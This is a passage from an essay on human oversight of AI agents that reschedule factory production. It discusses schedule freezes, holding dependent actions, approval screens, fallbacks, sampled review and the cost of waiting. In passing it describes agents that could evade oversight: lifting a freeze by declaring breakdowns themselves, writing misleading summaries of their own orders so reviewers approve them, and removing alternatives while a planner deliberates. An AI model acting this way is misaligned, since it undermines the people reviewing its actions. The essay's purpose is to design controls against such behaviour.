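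The old rule of freezing the schedule becomes more useful when agents replan continuously. An agent may swap two jobs to save €15 in transport, although the new set-up takes an operator 20 minutes. It may swap them back when the next truck is late. A freeze prevents many such changes without anyone having to review them, and gives people a schedule they can rely on.

A freeze prevents agents from rescheduling work after a breakdown, when they are most valuable. At 02:10 the frozen schedule still assigned the housings to a cell that no longer worked. The company therefore needs an exception for the jobs that a breakdown affects. The MES should declare the breakdown from machine data, because an agent that can declare one itself can lift the freeze at any time to make a change. A long freeze also makes a plant slow to accept urgent orders, and agents may make many hurried changes just before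 it begins.

### Holding only the dependent actions

If one disputed order stops the whole plan, managers will soon want fewer checks. Nannini and colleagues propose pausing only the actions that depend on the disputed one. The control software tracks which steps depend on which others and lets the unaffected ones continue. After a person has decided on the disputed action, the software rechecks the waiting steps against current data before releasing them.

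In the brake housing case, the 700 housings for cell B could have gone ahead while the S2 order waited. The second check would also matter, because S2 might have sold its free hours by 06:00.

The proposal defines dependence as the direct use of data from the held action, which is too narrow for a factory. Two jobs can compete for the same machine, truck or batch of castings without exchanging any data. For example, cell B might have a few spare hours for some of the 500 housings, but the agents might give those hours to another order while the planner is deciding. S2 may then be the only supplier that can deliver on time. The planner can still refuse, but the agents have removed the best alternative.

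Reservations reduce this problem. The purchasing agent could ask S2 to keep its bid open until 07:00, and cell B could hold its spare hours until then. Reserved capacity costs money if nobody uses it, so each reservation should have an expiry time.

### What the approval screen should show

A request such as the second S2 order can look harmless if the screen shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what people need to see to recognise that an action breaks the user's original instruction, either alone or in combination with earlier steps.

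In one experiment, 80 volunteers each saw one of four screens and approved or refused 12 actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke the instruction.

| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
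| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers with more information approved far fewer unsafe actions. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. After adjustment, stating it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with showing the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers who saw either the full log or the combined effect approved seven of 30 unsafe actions. The volunteers were unpaid and judged prepared scenarios, so the percentages may not apply to a planner at work.

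For the S2 plan, a useful screen could fit into a few lines:

- The purchase for this task totals €26,000. The limit is €20,000.
- S2's record does not show which drawing revision its approval covers. The current revision is D.
- S3 is cheaper but would deliver at 20:00, two hours late.
- Without a supplier, 700 of the 1,200 housings will be ready on time.
- S2 will start cutting at 07:30. The company can cancel until then.

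The last line follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that permission requests should show whether the user can recover from the action. The screen should also let the planner change the plan, such as by reducing the quantity or asking for another supplier. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who then changes the details of an action or adds information before it goes ahead.

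A clear screen can still mislead a planner, because it cannot show a telephone call that nobody recorded and because the planner may trust a tidy summary more than a messy log. The *Singapore Consensus* also mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to get past human reviewers. The purchasing agent should therefore not write the summary of its own order. Hossain and colleagues compile their summaries from recorded events rather than the agent's account.

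### Stopping and returning to a known plan

For a stop button to work, the company has to prepare a fallback plan that does not depend on everything working. The last schedule that a person approved is not enough, because at 02:14 it still assigned 1,200 housings to the failed cell. The fallback could finish jobs already started, keep the approved schedule on the working machines, cancel supplier orders that can still be cancelled, and leave the rest to the planner.

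The agents' behavior can also trigger the fallback, so that it doesn't depend on a person noticing the problem. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A factory could use a similar rule for agents that repeatedly run into limits or get stuck in a loop, as the orchestrator did in the experiment by Köhle and colleagues.

This design is for cases where a plan goes wrong faster than people can understand it. It fails if the fallback is out of date or if nobody knows how to run the plant without agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that users regularly do the task without AI to maintain their skills. For planners, this could mean working one shift a month without agents. Returning to manual approval can also give the planner dozens of decisions while the plan is already failing, so the fallback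 should be able to run for an hour or two without the planner's decisions.

### Sampled review and named cover

The agents would carry out the other 564 daily reallocations without approval. If day staff examine 12 of these at random and spend ten minutes on each, the work takes two hours. If 2% of the reallocations rely on an outdated approval, the chance that a day's sample contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%. Over ten days, or 120 cases, the chance rises to about 91%.

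Sampling is therefore good at finding recurring faults but likely to miss a single bad order. It can also reveal problems in categories that the company considered safe, which a review of expensive orders alone would miss. But the reviewers have to compare the record with independent facts, such as the customer's approval and the current drawing. If they check only that every field has an entry, they could examine the S2 orders and find nothing wrong.

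The company can measure whether its reviewers are still paying attention by planting errors in the plans they review, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests. For example, it might occasionally send a planner a plan with an expired approval, set up so that it cannot trigger a real order. If the planner used to notice four out of five planted errors and now notices one in five, the workload is probably too high. The company should tell planners about these tests and use the results to adjust their workload, not to punish them. Otherwise, planners may refuse anything unusual.

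Every shift also needs a named person who has accepted responsibility for the agents, and a deputy for when that person is ill or busy, so that the agents can refer decisions to someone at 02:13. The person responsible needs enough time for the expected number of cases, access to the records and the power to refuse. Without these, they would be in the moral crumple zone described earlier.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve. A night planner whose bonus depends on punctual deliveries has a reason to accept S2, so a quality engineer should decide when a part's approval is unclear. If a small company has no quality engineer at night, agents should wait until morning to place such orders.

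### The brake-housing night again

Under these rules the night could have gone as follows. The example assumes that the customer has approved cell B for drawing D.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The machining cell fails. The MES declares a breakdown, which lifts the freeze for the 1,200 housings only. |
| 02:11 | The agents move 700 housings to cell B. The jobs that operators have already set up there stay in place. |
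| 02:12 | The purchasing agent requests €26,000 from S2. The ERP system refuses, and all further purchases for T1 now need a person. |
| 02:13 | The control software holds the S2 order. S2 agrees to keep its bid open until 07:00. |
| 02:20 | The night planner reads the screen, cannot confirm S2's approval and refers the case to the quality engineer on the early shift. |
| 06:10 | The quality engineer finds that S2's approval covers revision C, not D. |
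| 06:20 | The planner asks the customer for a permit and sends S2 the current drawing. |

If the revision only corrected a note on the drawing, the customer might issue the permit before 07:00. Brandt, the operations manager, could then approve the €26,000 and S2 could start at 07:30 as planned. If the change affected the shape of the housing, the customer would probably refuse the permit. The company would then deliver 700 housings on time and the other 500 late, but it could warn the customer almost 11 hours ahead.

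The agents still did most of the work within three minutes, and the planner spent perhaps ten minutes on the case before the early shift. The decision about S2 took about four hours longer than in the original case, but this did not delay the first cut, because S2 would not have started before 07:30 anyway.

The rules cover different faults. If S2 had charged €38 per housing, the total of €19,000 would have been within the authority limit, but the order would still have needed prior approval because the drawing revision was missing from S2's record. If a correct approval had been on file, only the limit would have sent the order to a person. If S2's record had wrongly shown approval for revision D and the price had been €38, the order would have passed both checks. A random sample might have found the mistake later, but probably not before the first cut.

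### What waiting costs

The company in this example had almost 16 hours, but in many cases a delay means a missed delivery or a stopped assembly line, and the customer may charge for every minute. Nannini and colleagues address this by proposing that providers document the consequences of not performing an action, including how urgent the action is and how its absence would affect the business.

A rough calculation shows when the objection is right. Let *p* be the probability that a plan is bad, *r* the chance that the reviewer stops a bad plan, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *c* the cost of each minute of delay and *t* the length of the delay in minutes. Ignoring the reviewer's wages, review pays for itself if

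*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* × *t*.

With *p* = 1%, *r* = 50% and the €900,000 recall from the earlier example, the left side is €4,500. If waiting costs nothing for the next few hours, as with S2, review is clearly worthwhile. If a stopped line costs €1,000 a minute, a four-minute review costs €4,000 and is barely worthwhile, while an hour's review costs €60,000 and is not worthwhile.

Reviewers also refuse good plans, which strengthens the objection. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people with the best screen refused 17 of 120 legitimate actions, or about 14%. At that rate, a planner who sees 36 plans a day, nearly all of them sound, would wrongly refuse about five. Similarly, the overrides at the car-parts retailer were costly because the merchants often changed decisions that were better than their own.

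For ordinary moves between approved machines, the manager is therefore right, and routine prior approval would do more harm than good. Automatic checks suit these cases better because they take seconds and are not affected by fatigue, but they can miss problems that are not obvious. Claude Code's automated check stopped clearly dangerous commands, but an order to S2 looks like any other purchase unless the software can compare the approval with the drawing.

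The calculation does not justify skipping an approval that the customer or the law requires. IATF 16949 has no exception for expensive delays, and a brake failure can injure people as well as lead to a recall. If waiting for a part approval at night costs too much, the company should get a backup supplier approved beforehand or keep enough finished housings in stock to cover the wait, since a day's stock might well cost less than a stopped line.

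Sometimes nobody will respond to a proposed change in time, so the company has to decide in advance what happens then. A move between approved cells can go ahead if the planner has not objected within five minutes. An order to a supplier whose approval status is unclear should expire if the planner has not approved it by the last moment at which the supplier could still deliver on schedule. The screen should show this deadline so that the planner knows how much time is left to check.
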